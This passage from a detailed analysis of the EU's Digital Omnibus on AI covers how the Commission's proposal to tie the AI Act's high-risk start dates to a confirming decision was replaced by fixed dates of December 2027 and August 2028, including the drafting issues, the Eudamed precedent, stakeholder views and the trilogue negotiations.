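- **Prohibited practices (Chapter II):** 2 February 2025.
- **General-purpose AI models (Chapter V):** 2 August 2025, apart from the fines for their providers, which followed a year later.
- **National authorities and notified bodies (Chapter III, Section 4):** 2 August 2025.
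- **Standards, conformity assessment and registration (Chapter III, Section 5):** 2 August 2026, the general date.
- **Transparency duties (Article 50):** also 2 August 2026, although the Commission proposed to give generative systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to mark their output in machine-readable form.

Keeping Section 4's start date made sense because member states must designate notified bodies before any provider can use one. Section 5 would also have started on time, but it would have had almost nothing to regulate, because its conformity assessment applies to high-risk systems and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in Section 1. The Commission told national officials that no AI system would be high-risk until Section 1 applied.

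The delay therefore reached further than the wording of point (d) suggests. The Commission gave the example of Article 86, which is outside Chapter III and entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on an Annex III system. The Commission explained that this article could apply from August 2026 but would have no practical effect yet. A job applicant rejected with the help of the CV-sorting tool could not have used the article to get an explanation. The same reasoning covers other duties that the Act attaches to high-risk systems, such as reporting serious incidents and monitoring a system after its sale.

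The Commission's proposal would have let some preparatory provisions start sooner. Articles 102 to 110, which would have applied at once, amend other EU laws so that, for instance, future rules on aircraft take the AI requirements into account. The proposal also moved the permission to process sensitive personal data for detecting bias from Article 10, in Section 2, to a new Article 4a in Chapter I, outside the sections that point (d) would have postponed. A provider could then have used data on ethnicity or health, under strict conditions, to test a recruitment tool for bias before it had a duty to do so.

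The proposal would also have postponed Article 6(5), probably unintentionally, because it is in Section 1. That article requires the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Denmark raised the problem in February 2026, when the Council was working on a later draft that postponed the same sections. It wrote in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) that the deadline for these guidelines seemed to have moved as well. The Commission's version would have been circular, because guidelines were among the tools on which the confirming decision could rest, but the duty to write these guidelines would not have applied until after that decision or until the backstop date. The adopted regulation exempts Article 6(5) from the delay.

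### Two dates for the same products

The proposal also had a drafting error that affected Annex I systems. Article 6(1) makes these systems high-risk, and point (c) of Article 113 sets a start date of 2 August 2027 for Article 6(1) and "the corresponding obligations". William Fry's side-by-side comparison of the two versions shows that the Commission added point (d) but left point (c) in place, so Article 113 would have contained two start dates for the same provision.

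The two dates would have matched only if the Commission had adopted its decision on 2 August 2026. If it had adopted the decision on 1 December 2026, the start date for the maker of the surgical robot would have been 2 August 2027 under point (c) and 1 December 2027 under point (d). Without any decision, the dates would have been a year apart.

A court would probably have followed point (d). It was the newer provision, and recital 22 leaves little doubt that the Commission wanted 2 August 2028 as the latest date for Annex I systems. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles.

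Point (c) would have a purpose of its own if the "corresponding obligations" were those outside Sections 1 to 3, such as conformity assessment and incident reporting. Those obligations would then have started in August 2027, while the requirements themselves waited for point (d). But this reading does not resolve the conflict over Article 6(1), which belongs to Section 1 and so falls under both points. If point (c) had prevailed, the surgical robot would have been high-risk from August 2027, up to a year before the requirements for its design applied, and its maker might have had to report serious incidents during that time. This would have contradicted the Commission's assurance that no system would be high-risk before the requirements applied.

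A smaller problem was that point (d) had no specific start date rule for systems that fall under both annexes. A medical device that recognises emotions, for example, could be high-risk both as a product and because of its use. The Commission proposed that the provider of such a system follow the assessment procedure in the product law. Read literally, however, point (d) would have applied the rules to the device from the earlier Annex III date, even though the provider had to go through the slower product assessment.

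The Council corrected the overlap between points (c) and (d) early in the negotiations. In the Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February, the new dates replace point (c), whereas the Commission had placed them alongside it. The correction may have been a by-product of the switch to fixed dates. In the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2026) note of January, the presidency, which chairs the Council's meetings, gave legal certainty and predictability as reasons for the switch and did not mention the overlap. The adopted regulation, available on EUR-Lex, also replaces point (c), so Annex I systems now have a single start date.

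## What would have counted as ready

To start the countdown, the Commission had to confirm that "adequate measures in support of compliance with Chapter III are available". The proposal did not define "adequate". Recital 22 gives only examples of the measures, which "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. The Commission could have relied on all three, one of them, or something else.

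Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the start of the high-risk rules depended on a Commission decision and not on the "mere 'availability'" of standards. The rules could have started without any standards, or months after standards became available. It is therefore slightly wrong to describe the proposal as a delay until the standards were ready.

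The rules could probably have started while the shortage of authorities, one of the Commission's reasons for the delay, continued. Point (d) did not require the Commission to check that authorities and assessors were in place, and all of the recital's examples are documents. However, the condition referred to all of Chapter III, including the provisions on notified bodies and conformity assessment, even though the proposal postponed only Sections 1 to 3. Someone could therefore have argued that measures were inadequate while the provider of an emotion recognition system had no notified body available.

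### Standards, common specifications and guidelines compared

| | Harmonised standards | Common specifications | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | CEN and CENELEC | Commission | Commission |
| Procedure | Request, drafting, public enquiry, weighted vote, Commission assessment, citation in the Official Journal | Article 41 conditions, consultation of stakeholders, vote by member states | Drafting and consultation, no vote |
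| Likely time | About three and a half years from the 2023 request to first delivery, on the drafters' 2025 forecast | Perhaps a year or more, because the Commission would have to write the technical content | Months |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity, and a provider that departs from them must justify its alternative | Not binding, no presumption |
| Who can block them | National standards bodies, or the Commission by refusing to cite them | A qualified majority of member states | Nobody outside the Commission |

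The Commission has a part in all three. Standards are the only one of the three that it depends on another organisation to write. Even then, as the European Ombudsman notes, the Commission issues the request and evaluates the result.

Common specifications look like the obvious way around a slow standards committee, since they offer the same presumption. Article 41, which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act website, makes them hard to use. The Commission must have requested a harmonised standard, and at least one of the following must be true:

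- none of the European standards organisations accepted the request;
- they did not deliver the standards by the deadline;
- the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns;
- the standards do not comply with the request.

The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements concerned, with no prospect of one "within a reasonable period".

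Before preparing a draft, the Commission must tell the EU's committee on standards that it considers these conditions fulfilled. While drafting, it must consult the advisory forum, a body of stakeholders set up under the Act. Representatives of the member states then vote on the finished text under the examination procedure.

By November 2025 the Commission could easily show that CEN and CENELEC had missed their 31 August deadline. It was harder to show that the standards would not arrive within a "reasonable period", because the two organisations were forecasting them for the fourth quarter of 2026. If a wait of about a year is reasonable, the Commission could not lawfully adopt common specifications while that forecast was credible. Each new promise of delivery made common specifications harder to justify. Under Recital 121 of the AI Act, they are an exceptional fallback, and the Commission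 should consider whether technical complexity explains a delay. Article 41 therefore suits a case where standardisation has failed better than one where it is merely late.

For high-risk systems, the Commission can write common specifications only for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, such as data quality and human oversight. Quality management is in Section 3, so a common specification could not have replaced the standard on it.

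Where common specifications exist, they constrain providers more than standards do. A recruitment firm that ignores a harmonised standard only has to meet the Act's requirements some other way, but if it ignored a common specification, it would have to justify that its own solution was at least equivalent. This may be why MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* calls them "mandatory". It reports that Commission officials told EU lawmakers they were not considering any. Common specifications are also temporary, because the Commission must repeal the overlapping parts once the Official Journal cites a standard on the same requirements. A firm that had built its documentation around those parts might then have to redo it.

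Guidelines avoid most of these obstacles. In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission listed twelve sets of guidelines it was already preparing. They included guidelines on the high-risk requirements, on what counts as a substantial modification of a system, and on a simplified quality management system for smaller firms.

The rules for general-purpose AI models show how late such documents can arrive. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Commission published a code of practice for these models on 10 July 2025 and guidelines on 18 July. The duties began on 2 August, fifteen days after the guidelines. A six-month waiting period would have been a clear improvement.

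### Starting the rules with guidelines alone

The Commission could have met the condition with documents it wrote itself. If it had published its guidelines on the high-risk requirements and adopted the confirming decision on the same day, the firm selling the CV-sorting tool would have had to comply six months later, even if CEN and CENELEC had not finished any standards and no other institution had agreed to the start date.

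The proposal's wording supports the reading that publishing guidance could have been a reason to start applying the high-risk rules. The memorandum refers to linking the timeline to "standards or other support tools", and recital 22 lists the late arrival of "alternative guidance" among the problems to solve.

The word "adequate" must have set some limit, however. Commercial providers of emotion recognition systems and some manufacturers of Annex I products need harmonised standards or common specifications to avoid an outside assessor, and even detailed guidelines cannot replace these. Guidelines would have been more useful to the recruitment firm, which assesses itself in any case.

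The Commission probably would not have relied on guidelines alone, since it had given the lack of standards as a main reason for the delay. It could more plausibly have combined guidelines with standards. If the standards on quality management and cybersecurity had been ready in early 2027 but the one on bias had not, the Commission could have published guidelines on bias and declared the whole set adequate. Providers would then have had the least legal protection on bias, one of the subjects on which the drafters had found it hardest to agree.

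### What the text left open

The proposal set no minimum number of requirements that the tools had to cover. CEN and CENELEC were working on ten subjects, and the Commission could have treated ten standards, or only six, as adequate. The Commission did not have to publish criteria in advance, so a provider following the committee's progress could not have worked out how soon the high-risk rules would start.

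The text also did not explain what to do if the tools were adequate for only some systems. Both waiting periods ran from the same decision, so if the available standards had worked well for recruitment software but badly for surgical robots, the Commission would have had to start the rules for both or delay them for both. Read literally, point (d) would have started the twelve months for Annex I systems even if the decision covered only Annex III systems.

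The proposal is not entirely clear on whether the Commission had to adopt a decision once good tools existed, but on balance it seems to have given the Commission a power to do so rather than a duty. Point (d) provided that the rules would apply "following the adoption of a decision" and set out what would happen without one. It did not require the Commission to adopt a decision, to review the available tools at intervals or to explain why it was waiting. However, Recital 22 stated that the Commission "should" confirm availability by decision, which suggests some expectation that it would.

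Member states would probably have had no vote on the confirming decision. EU law normally gives a committee of national representatives a say over implementing acts, but the proposal does not call this decision one. Point (d), recital 22 and the memorandum refer simply to a "decision", whereas the proposal uses "implementing act" elsewhere, for example in the new Article 75(1a) on the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises certain AI systems. Point (d) also does not mention the examination procedure, the form of committee vote that Article 41 expressly requires for common specifications.

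The Commission needed the member states' approval to request standards and to adopt common specifications. Oddly, the proposal would have let it decide alone that these documents, or its own guidelines, were good enough to start the rules across the Union.

The text also had no rule on withdrawing the Commission's decision. Under general principles of EU law, an institution can withdraw an unlawful decision within a reasonable time if it respects the legitimate expectations of people who relied on the decision. The Commission could perhaps have withdrawn a decision based on a factual mistake, such as the belief that a standard covered something it did not, but a change of mind about whether the industry was ready would not have been enough.

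### How a court could have reviewed the decision

Because the confirming decision would have had legal effects, the EU courts could have reviewed it under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A member state, Parliament or the Council could have brought a case without showing a special interest. A company would have had to show that the decision concerned it directly and needed no further implementing measures. The recruitment firm could reasonably have argued that it met this test, since the decision would have triggered its duties automatically. The time limit for bringing a case is two months.

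Winning in court would have been harder, because where a law leaves the Commission a technical judgement, the courts do not normally replace it with their own. They check whether the Commission got the facts right, examined the matter carefully, gave reasons and avoided a manifest error. They would have annulled a decision that relied on an unpublished standard, but would probably have upheld one that relied on thorough guidelines, because recital 22 names guidelines as a possible measure.

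Even a successful challenge might have achieved little. Suppose the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 March 2027, so that the Annex III rules started on 1 September. Annulment would have moved the start to the backstop date of 2 December 2027, three months later. Bringing a case does not suspend a decision unless the court orders suspension, and a judgment usually takes well over a year. By then the rules would have applied anyway, and the case would have mattered mainly to a firm facing a fine for its conduct during those three months.

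People who wanted an earlier start would have had a weaker position. Article 265 allows an action against an institution that fails to act when it has a duty to, but the applicant must first call on it to act and give it two months to respond. In 2015 the General Court ruled for Sweden against the Commission, which had missed a deadline for setting criteria to identify hormone-disrupting chemicals. The law in that case provided that the Commission "shall" adopt them by December 2013. Point (d) did not use "shall" for the decision or set a deadline for it, and it set out what would happen if no decision came. A member state that sued to bring the rules forward would therefore probably have lost, and a rejected job applicant might not even have had standing to sue.

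### Eudamed, a conditional start that took years

The EU had already tried linking duties to the Commission's confirmation that a tool was ready. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires manufacturers, notified bodies and others to enter information in Eudamed, a database run by the Commission. The duties tied to Eudamed begin only after the Commission gives notice that the database works.

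The condition was much more precise than the one in the AI proposal. Advisera's *Article 34* reproduces the original provision. The Commission had to draw up functional specifications with the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states. It then had to obtain an independent audit, verify that the database met the specifications, consult the group and publish a notice in the Official Journal. The Commission was supposed to plan to publish the notice by 25 March 2020. Under Article 123(3), most of the duties would apply six months after the notice (point (d)), and the duties to register devices and certificates would apply 24 months after it (point (e)).

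The Commission missed the date, and Brennan (2019) reported in *Eudamed to Launch in 2022 for Both Devices and IVDs* that the Eudamed database would be delayed by two years, to May 2022. The Commission had concluded that the database would be fully functional only when all six of its modules worked, both separately and together. In their joint paper *Interim measures applicable in the absence of MDR EUDAMED* (2020), device industry associations regretted the delay and asked that stopgap arrangements put no extra burden on anyone.

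The medical device regulation began to apply on 26 May 2021, before its database, Eudamed, was complete. The corresponding reporting and registration provisions of the old directives stayed in force, and the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on harmonised administrative practices and alternative technical solutions* (2021) set out 31 pages of workarounds. Notified bodies were to share certain documents through secure online folders. Manufacturers of implants had to write a safety summary that was meant to be available to patients in Eudamed. Until the database was ready, they could supply the summary on request or state where the public could find it.

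Parts of the database were usable long before they became compulsory. The European Commission opened the company registration module for voluntary use in December 2020, and the modules for registering devices and certificates in October 2021. But a single notice had to cover the whole database, so the unfinished module on clinical investigations delayed compulsory use of the rest. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1860* (2024) changed this by allowing a separate notice for each electronic system, with the related duties generally following six months later.

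An independent auditor reported on four modules on 18 June 2025, and the Commission adopted the notice more than five months later, in *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/2371* (2025). It published the decision on 27 November, eight days after proposing the Digital Omnibus on AI. The notice came five years and eight months after the original target date. The European Commission's *Latest updates* page gives 28 May 2026 as the start of mandatory use.

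Osborne Clarke's *EU triggers mandatory Eudamed use for diagnostics and medtech from May 2026* (2025) noted that the remaining two modules, on vigilance and clinical studies, were still to come. The British diagnostics association BIVDA cites a Commission timeline under which the vigilance module becomes mandatory in the second quarter of 2027.

The Eudamed precedent partly supports the AI proposal and partly counts against it. Eudamed had no final deadline, so the delay could continue until the software was finished. The AI proposal's backstop dates would have prevented such an open-ended delay to the high-risk rules. But the Commission proposed a single decision for every requirement and both annexes only 17 months after the legislature had abandoned a single notice for Eudamed. The Commission could have reduced this problem by declaring an incomplete set of tools adequate, but providers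 would then have had less legal certainty.

Unlike the rules for Eudamed, the AI proposal also required no specifications, audit or consultation of the member states, even though the Commission would have been judging its own guidelines. A database is admittedly easier to audit than a standard. An auditor can test whether a manufacturer can register a device, but the adequacy of a standard on bias is partly a political question.

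The Eudamed delay postponed only certain duties connected with the database, and the safety requirements for medical devices still applied. The AI proposal would have postponed the substantive requirements themselves. In the meantime, the recruitment firm would still have had to obey data protection and equality law, but no earlier AI law would have required it to test its training data for bias or build in human oversight.

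The titles of two Commission acts bear on whether member states would have had a vote on the confirming decision. The Treaty requires the word "implementing" in the title of implementing acts. The Commission's request for the AI standards, which needed the approval of national representatives, is a "Commission Implementing Decision", while the Eudamed notice is a plain "Commission Decision". The confirming decision would most likely have resembled the Eudamed notice in form, but without the consultation that preceded that notice.

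### The case for waiting and the incentive to be late

The principle behind the condition is attractive. A legislature that writes "appropriate level of accuracy" and leaves the detail to standards has promised companies some help. If the duty applies before the standards are ready, firms have to guess what it requires, and authorities in different countries may guess differently. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), a paper from a technology industry association, warned of a "compliance cliff" caused by missing standards and guidance. The cost is likely to be hardest on small providers, which cannot easily pay for legal advice or for redesigning a product twice.

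This argument is strongest for systems that depend on standards or outside assessors to reach the market, such as emotion recognition. It is weaker for the recruitment tool, because a firm can keep logs, write documentation and check its data for bias without a standard. A condition covering all the requirements would also have delayed the ones firms could already meet.

The condition also gave some of the companies that help draft the standards a reason to prefer that they be late. A provider whose system would fail the requirements saves money until they apply. It could delay the standards by asking for another clause to be reconsidered, submitting more comments or holding out for wording that others could not accept. Conscientious experts do these things too, which makes deliberate delay almost impossible to prove. None of the evidence on JTC 21's delays shows that anyone slowed the work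 on purpose.

A later start would have given providers more time to comply, and each month of delay would have let more systems qualify for a lasting exemption. According to Recital 21 of the proposal, a provider that had lawfully sold a single unit of a system before the rules started could go on selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design did not change significantly. The recruitment firm could have sold its first copy the day before the start date and kept selling the same version for years. Systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 in any case.

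Several things limited the incentive to delay the standards. The gain was smaller than the 16-month headline delay suggests, because CEN and CENELEC did not expect any standards before the last quarter of 2026. If the Commission had been able to decide on 1 December 2026, holding up that decision until the following June would have postponed the Annex III rules by about six months. Companies also had conflicting interests. A firm that had already paid for compliance would lose its advantage over slower competitors, and the consultancies on the committee could expect to sell advice once a standard existed. No company could block a standard alone, because the national bodies vote.

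The Commission's freedom to rely on guidelines was perhaps the most important limit, because it let the Commission go ahead if the drafters stalled. But that threat would have worked only if the Commission was prepared to start the rules without standards, which would have put providers in the situation the condition was meant to prevent. A strict condition would have given the standards committee control over when the rules started, while the looser one left that control with the Commission and gave providers no firm assurance that a standard would come first. CADE described the result for businesses as a "moving target".

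The Commission had an incentive to wait. Deciding early would have exposed it to complaints from companies that the tools were inadequate, while it did not have to justify waiting for the backstop date. A court could hardly have forced it to decide, so the easiest course would have been to do nothing and let the rules start on the fixed backstop date.

Companies that want to delay the high-risk rules can still benefit from late standards when the start date is fixed. They cited missing standards when they asked for a postponement in 2025, and they could do so again before any later deadline. But they would have to persuade the Commission to propose a new law, and Parliament and the Council to pass it in public. If the rules had started only when standards were ready, slow drafting could have postponed them, up to the backstop date, without a new law.

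## How Parliament and Council replaced the condition with fixed dates

The Council's presidency had removed the condition from its draft by the end of January 2026, about two months after the Commission proposed it. Parliament's negotiators left the condition out of their draft in February. Both kept the two backstop dates as fixed start dates, so the institutions already agreed on when the rules should start before they began negotiating with each other in March.

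### Whether companies could plan for an unknown date

Companies disagreed about whether the start should depend on the standards. Maria Niestadt of the European Parliamentary Research Service set out their positions in a briefing of March 2026. CCIA Europe, an association of computer and communications companies, considered a delay necessary but wanted fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the European Outdoor Group, FESI, the sporting goods industry's federation, called for legal certainty and the removal of the condition, and would have preferred one date for both annexes. The argument for certainty is that companies that have to hire staff, redesign products or book assessors need to know their deadline.

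SMEunited, which represents small businesses, took the opposite view. It argued that the link was necessary because small firms must be able to rely on standards and practical guidance before the rules apply. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the rules to start one year after the standards were in place, which was more time than the Commission had offered. If the last standard had been ready on 1 March 2027, the rules would have started in March 2028, three months after the Annex III backstop date.

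The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, also supported tying the deadlines to the standards. It adopted its opinion on 18 March 2026, five days after the Council settled on fixed dates and the same day Parliament's committees voted for them, so the opinion had little chance of changing either position.

The planning problem was smaller than it sounds. If the Commission had waited for the first standards and adopted its confirming decision in December 2026, the Annex III rules would have started in June 2027, only about six months before the backstop date. The firm that sells the CV-sorting tool could have planned for June, but it would have paid for the work earlier, perhaps before the standards it needed were finished.

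A fixed date removes this cost, but it does not guarantee SMEunited's members that a standard will exist when the rules start. The Commission's proposal did not guarantee this either, because it included backstop dates, so SMEunited was asking for a stricter condition than the Commission had proposed.

### How much freedom the Commission should have

A different objection was that the Commission would have had too much discretion, and this lay behind CADE's complaint about moving deadlines. The end dates, which the Commission had described as a safeguard, ruled out an endless postponement but did not protect companies from an early start based on guidelines alone.

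Parliament and the presidency gave predictability and legal certainty as their reasons for fixing the dates. They did not cite distrust of the Commission. The change still dealt with the discretion problem, because it left the Commission with nothing to decide. It also removed the Commission's power to start the rules early if the tools were ready.

### Whether any delay was acceptable

The two EU data protection bodies objected to the delay itself in a joint opinion published on 20 January 2026. The European Data Protection Board is made up mainly of the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. Both accepted that some of the reasons for the delay might be "at least partially objective", but they were concerned about fundamental rights at a time when AI was developing quickly. They asked Parliament and Council to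 consider keeping the existing timetable for certain duties, such as those on transparency.

The data protection bodies also pointed out that a delay would have effects beyond the new start date, because more systems would qualify for the exemption for those already on the market, according to Inside Privacy's legal blog article *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus*. They wanted any delay limited to what was strictly necessary. They also questioned whether the condition, which made the deadline movable, would undermine legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

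BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was also concerned about the delay. Shortly before the Commission published the proposal, civil society groups and trade unions had called in an open letter for an immediate halt to any attempt to reopen the AI Act. By February 2026 their demands were narrower, and a second letter called for the return of a duty that the Commission wanted to abolish, under which providers must register Annex III systems that they consider not to be high-risk.

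The critics had more success on registration than on the start date. EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned in their press release that abolishing the registration duty would encourage providers to claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny. Parliament and Council both kept the duty and removed only two items from the information providers must submit. But neither institution kept the 2026 timetable for any of the requirements that a high-risk system must meet.

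The Commission had already answered the argument about unprotected people in November by calling the delay proportionate. According to Niestadt's briefing, it estimated that changing the timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. There was no comparable estimate of what rejected job applicants or patients would lose, because the Commission had not prepared an impact assessment. Parliament had urged it in September 2025 to prepare one for every legislative proposal.

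Parliament and Council kept the backstop dates and dropped the condition, thereby choosing the longest delay the proposal allowed, 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems. This strengthened the objection to any delay. Anyone mainly concerned with early protection had reason to prefer the conditional start, if they believed the Commission would use its power to start the rules earlier.

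### Fixed dates in the drafts

Cyprus held the Council presidency in the first half of 2026. A timeline published by Mondaq (2026) dates the presidency's first compromise text to 23 January, three days after the joint opinion.

The member states then discussed two more drafts, but they were in a hurry. When Spain proposed adding a ban on certain AI systems to the omnibus, Belgium supported the aim but wrote in its comments to the Council of the EU that this should not delay the legislation. On 6 March, the presidency circulated an explanatory note on the third draft, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (Council of the EU, 2026), for a meeting three days later.

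On 13 March the member states' ambassadors agreed on the Council's negotiating mandate. The Council recorded their agreement without a vote count. Its press release, reprinted by the transatlantic chamber of commerce EACCNY, describes a shared "sense of urgency" and says the member states broadly kept to the Commission's approach, but presents the fixed timeline as one of the changes.

Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees shared the file. Their rapporteurs, the members who draft Parliament's position, were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. Parliament appointed them on 21 January, and they presented their draft report on 9 February. They agreed with the Commission that a postponement was "necessary", citing the late standards, guidelines and assessment arrangements, according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI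 Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026). They disagreed only about the method, and replaced the Commission's condition with fixed dates in the law itself.

Press reports in February 2026 of a delay to the end of 2027 referred to these drafts and could easily mislead readers. The AI Act had not changed, and the Annex III rules were still due to start on 2 August 2026 unless Parliament and Council adopted the amendment in time. The reported date had also been in the proposal since November, as the 2 December 2027 backstop for Annex III systems. The drafts turned this latest possible date into a definite one and gave Annex I systems until August 2028. The Commission also missed its deadline that month for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, which probably made a postponement look even more likely.

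Two of Parliament's committees approved the report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The full Parliament adopted its mandate on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Parliament's press release, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted as *Artificial Intelligence Act*, says the delay should ensure that guidance and standards are ready, and the fixed dates should provide predictability and legal certainty.

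Those two aims conflict somewhat, because a fixed date lets companies plan but cannot ensure that CEN and CENELEC finish the standards on time. Parliament was relying on a forecast of when the standards would be ready, as the legislature had in 2024, but with a longer margin. The standards' drafters were aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026, about a year before the new Annex III date.

### The four texts side by side

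EU negotiators use a four-column document that shows the Commission's proposal, the mandates of Parliament and Council, and the text agreed so far. The version of 8 May 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows each institution's changes to Article 113, which sets the start dates, and to the recitals that explain those dates.

| | Commission proposal | Parliament's mandate | Council's mandate | Draft agreement |
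|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start for Annex III systems | 6 months after the confirming decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start for Annex I systems | 12 months after the confirming decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Position in Article 113 | New point (d), with the old point (c) left in place | New point (d), with the old point (c) left in place | Replaces point (c) | Replaces point (c) |
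| Commission's duty to publish classification guidelines (Article 6(5)) | Postponed with the rest | Exempt from the delay | Postponed with the rest | Exempt from the delay |
| Recitals on compliance tools | The start depends on their availability | The Commission should ensure that they are in place "in due time" | Their timely availability "is important" | Both statements |

All four versions of recital 22 give the same reasons for a delay, starting with the late arrival of standards, common specifications and other guidance. Parliament and Council therefore accepted the Commission's account of the problem, but they deleted the mechanism it had proposed in response, including the decision, the two waiting periods and the list of tools that could have justified starting the rules.

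Parliament copied the Commission's error of leaving two start dates for Annex I systems in Article 113. With fixed dates, the two would always have been a year apart. The Council's mandate avoided this by replacing point (c), and the draft agreement followed the Council, although on 8 May a note beside the provision still marked it for Parliament to check.

Parliament exempted the duty to publish classification guidelines from the delay. The Council's mandate did not, despite Denmark's comment in February, but the draft agreement used Parliament's wording.

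Both institutions used recitals to try to make up for the missing condition. The Council wrote that guidance, standards, common specifications and codes of practice matter because they make compliance easier and reduce the risk that member states will interpret the rules differently. Parliament went further and made the Commission responsible for having support measures ready, to "avoid further delays". It is odd to demand this of the Commission alone, since CEN and CENELEC write the standards. Recitals create no duties of their own, so neither statement affects the start dates if the tools are late.

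### What the talks were about

Parliament and Council entered the negotiations with mandates that contained the same fixed deadlines, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The negotiations took place in trilogues, meetings at which representatives of Parliament, Council and Commission try to agree on one text. At the first trilogue, held on 26 March, shortly after Parliament's vote, each institution set out its priorities and left the detailed work to officials.

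By 17 April the officials had provisionally agreed on most of the proposal, according to a Council note to the ambassadors (Council of the EU, 2026). Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* describes the points settled by mid-April as mainly technical details, with the political ones still open.

The second trilogue, on 28 April, failed. Two days later the presidency listed the five topics that remained in Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note preparing the third meeting:

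- a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material;
- whether some or all product laws should move to a different part of Annex I, and how to define a safety component;
- which systems the Commission's AI Office should supervise, and which the national authorities;
- how much time generative systems already on the market should get to mark their output;
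- the deadline for member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision.

The start dates of the high-risk rules were not among them. The hardest dispute was over how far those rules should apply directly to AI in regulated products. The AI Act applies its requirements directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. For products covered by the laws in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, most of the requirements take effect only through the sector's own legislation. Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B, arguing that parallel rules would create overlaps and raise costs without protecting people any better.

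This mattered more to the maker of the surgical robot than the start date. Under Parliament's version, its AI requirements would have come through medical device law, and the AI Act's date of 2 August 2028 would have mattered much less. Several business organisations had called for this approach in a joint statement on 12 March, but the Standing Committee of European Doctors had warned that changes to laws such as the medical device regulation could leave the AI Act's safeguards without effect.

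Opposition in the Council was nearly unanimous. At the second trilogue the presidency instead offered Parliament six concessions, including a narrower definition of "safety component" and a way to limit the AI Act's requirements where a product law already contained similar ones. By the presidency's account, Parliament seemed "on the verge of accepting" but then decided the package was not enough. The presidency asked the ambassadors how much further they would go and gave them four options, the last of which was to move only the machinery regulation to Section B.

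The third trilogue began on 6 May and produced a provisional agreement nine hours later, early on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. Parliament got the transfer of machinery law, while the other product laws stayed in Section A. The negotiators also agreed on the new ban, which both institutions had wanted after a scandal over sexualised images produced with the chatbot Grok.

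The negotiators did bargain over dates where their mandates differed. The Commission and the Council wanted to give existing systems until 2 February 2027 to comply with the rule on marking AI-generated content, while Parliament wanted a deadline three months earlier, on 2 November 2026. They settled on 2 December 2026. None of the negotiators had a mandate to shorten the 16-month delay for recruitment and credit scoring systems.

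Parliament and Council probably found the backstop dates easy to agree on because the Commission had already proposed them. An earlier fixed date would have required a new forecast of when the standards would be ready, and a later one would have been hard to defend against the data protection bodies and consumer groups. Both mandates contained the same two dates, so renegotiating them would also have endangered an agreement that all three institutions needed before August.

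### The final votes and publication

The ambassadors confirmed the agreement on 13 May, and the presidency told Parliament in a letter that the Council would accept the text if Parliament adopted it unchanged. The Council published the letter with the agreed wording (Council of the EU, 2026). On 2 June Parliament's two committees approved the agreement by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light*, 2026).

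For the plenary vote on 16 June, Patriots for Europe, a right-wing group, tabled a motion asking Parliament to vote on individual amendments instead of the agreed text. It had tabled three amendments, and the European Conservatives and Reformists, another group on the right, had tabled eleven. If Parliament had passed the motion and then any of the amendments, its text would have differed from the one the Council had promised to accept, and the two institutions might have had to negotiate again with less than seven weeks to go. Parliament adopted the agreed text and none of the fourteen amendments, as Council of the EU (2026) recorded the next day.

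The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. It explained in a press release, republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Artificial Intelligence*, that Parliament and Council had given the file "utmost priority" because the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August. The text that Parliament had adopted became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (European Parliament, 2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date for Annex III systems.

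That is fast for an EU law. The Commission had proposed the regulation just over eight months earlier, while the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Because of this speed, some of the advice came too late to matter. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, adopted its opinion on 7 May, the day the negotiators reached their agreement.

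### If the act had missed 2 August

The second trilogue failed on 28 April, leaving 96 days for a new agreement, legal and linguistic checks, three more votes and publication before the existing rules were due to start on 2 August. The negotiators announced a deal in May, but a political agreement does not suspend a law, and the European Parliament said they intended to adopt the deal before the rules started.

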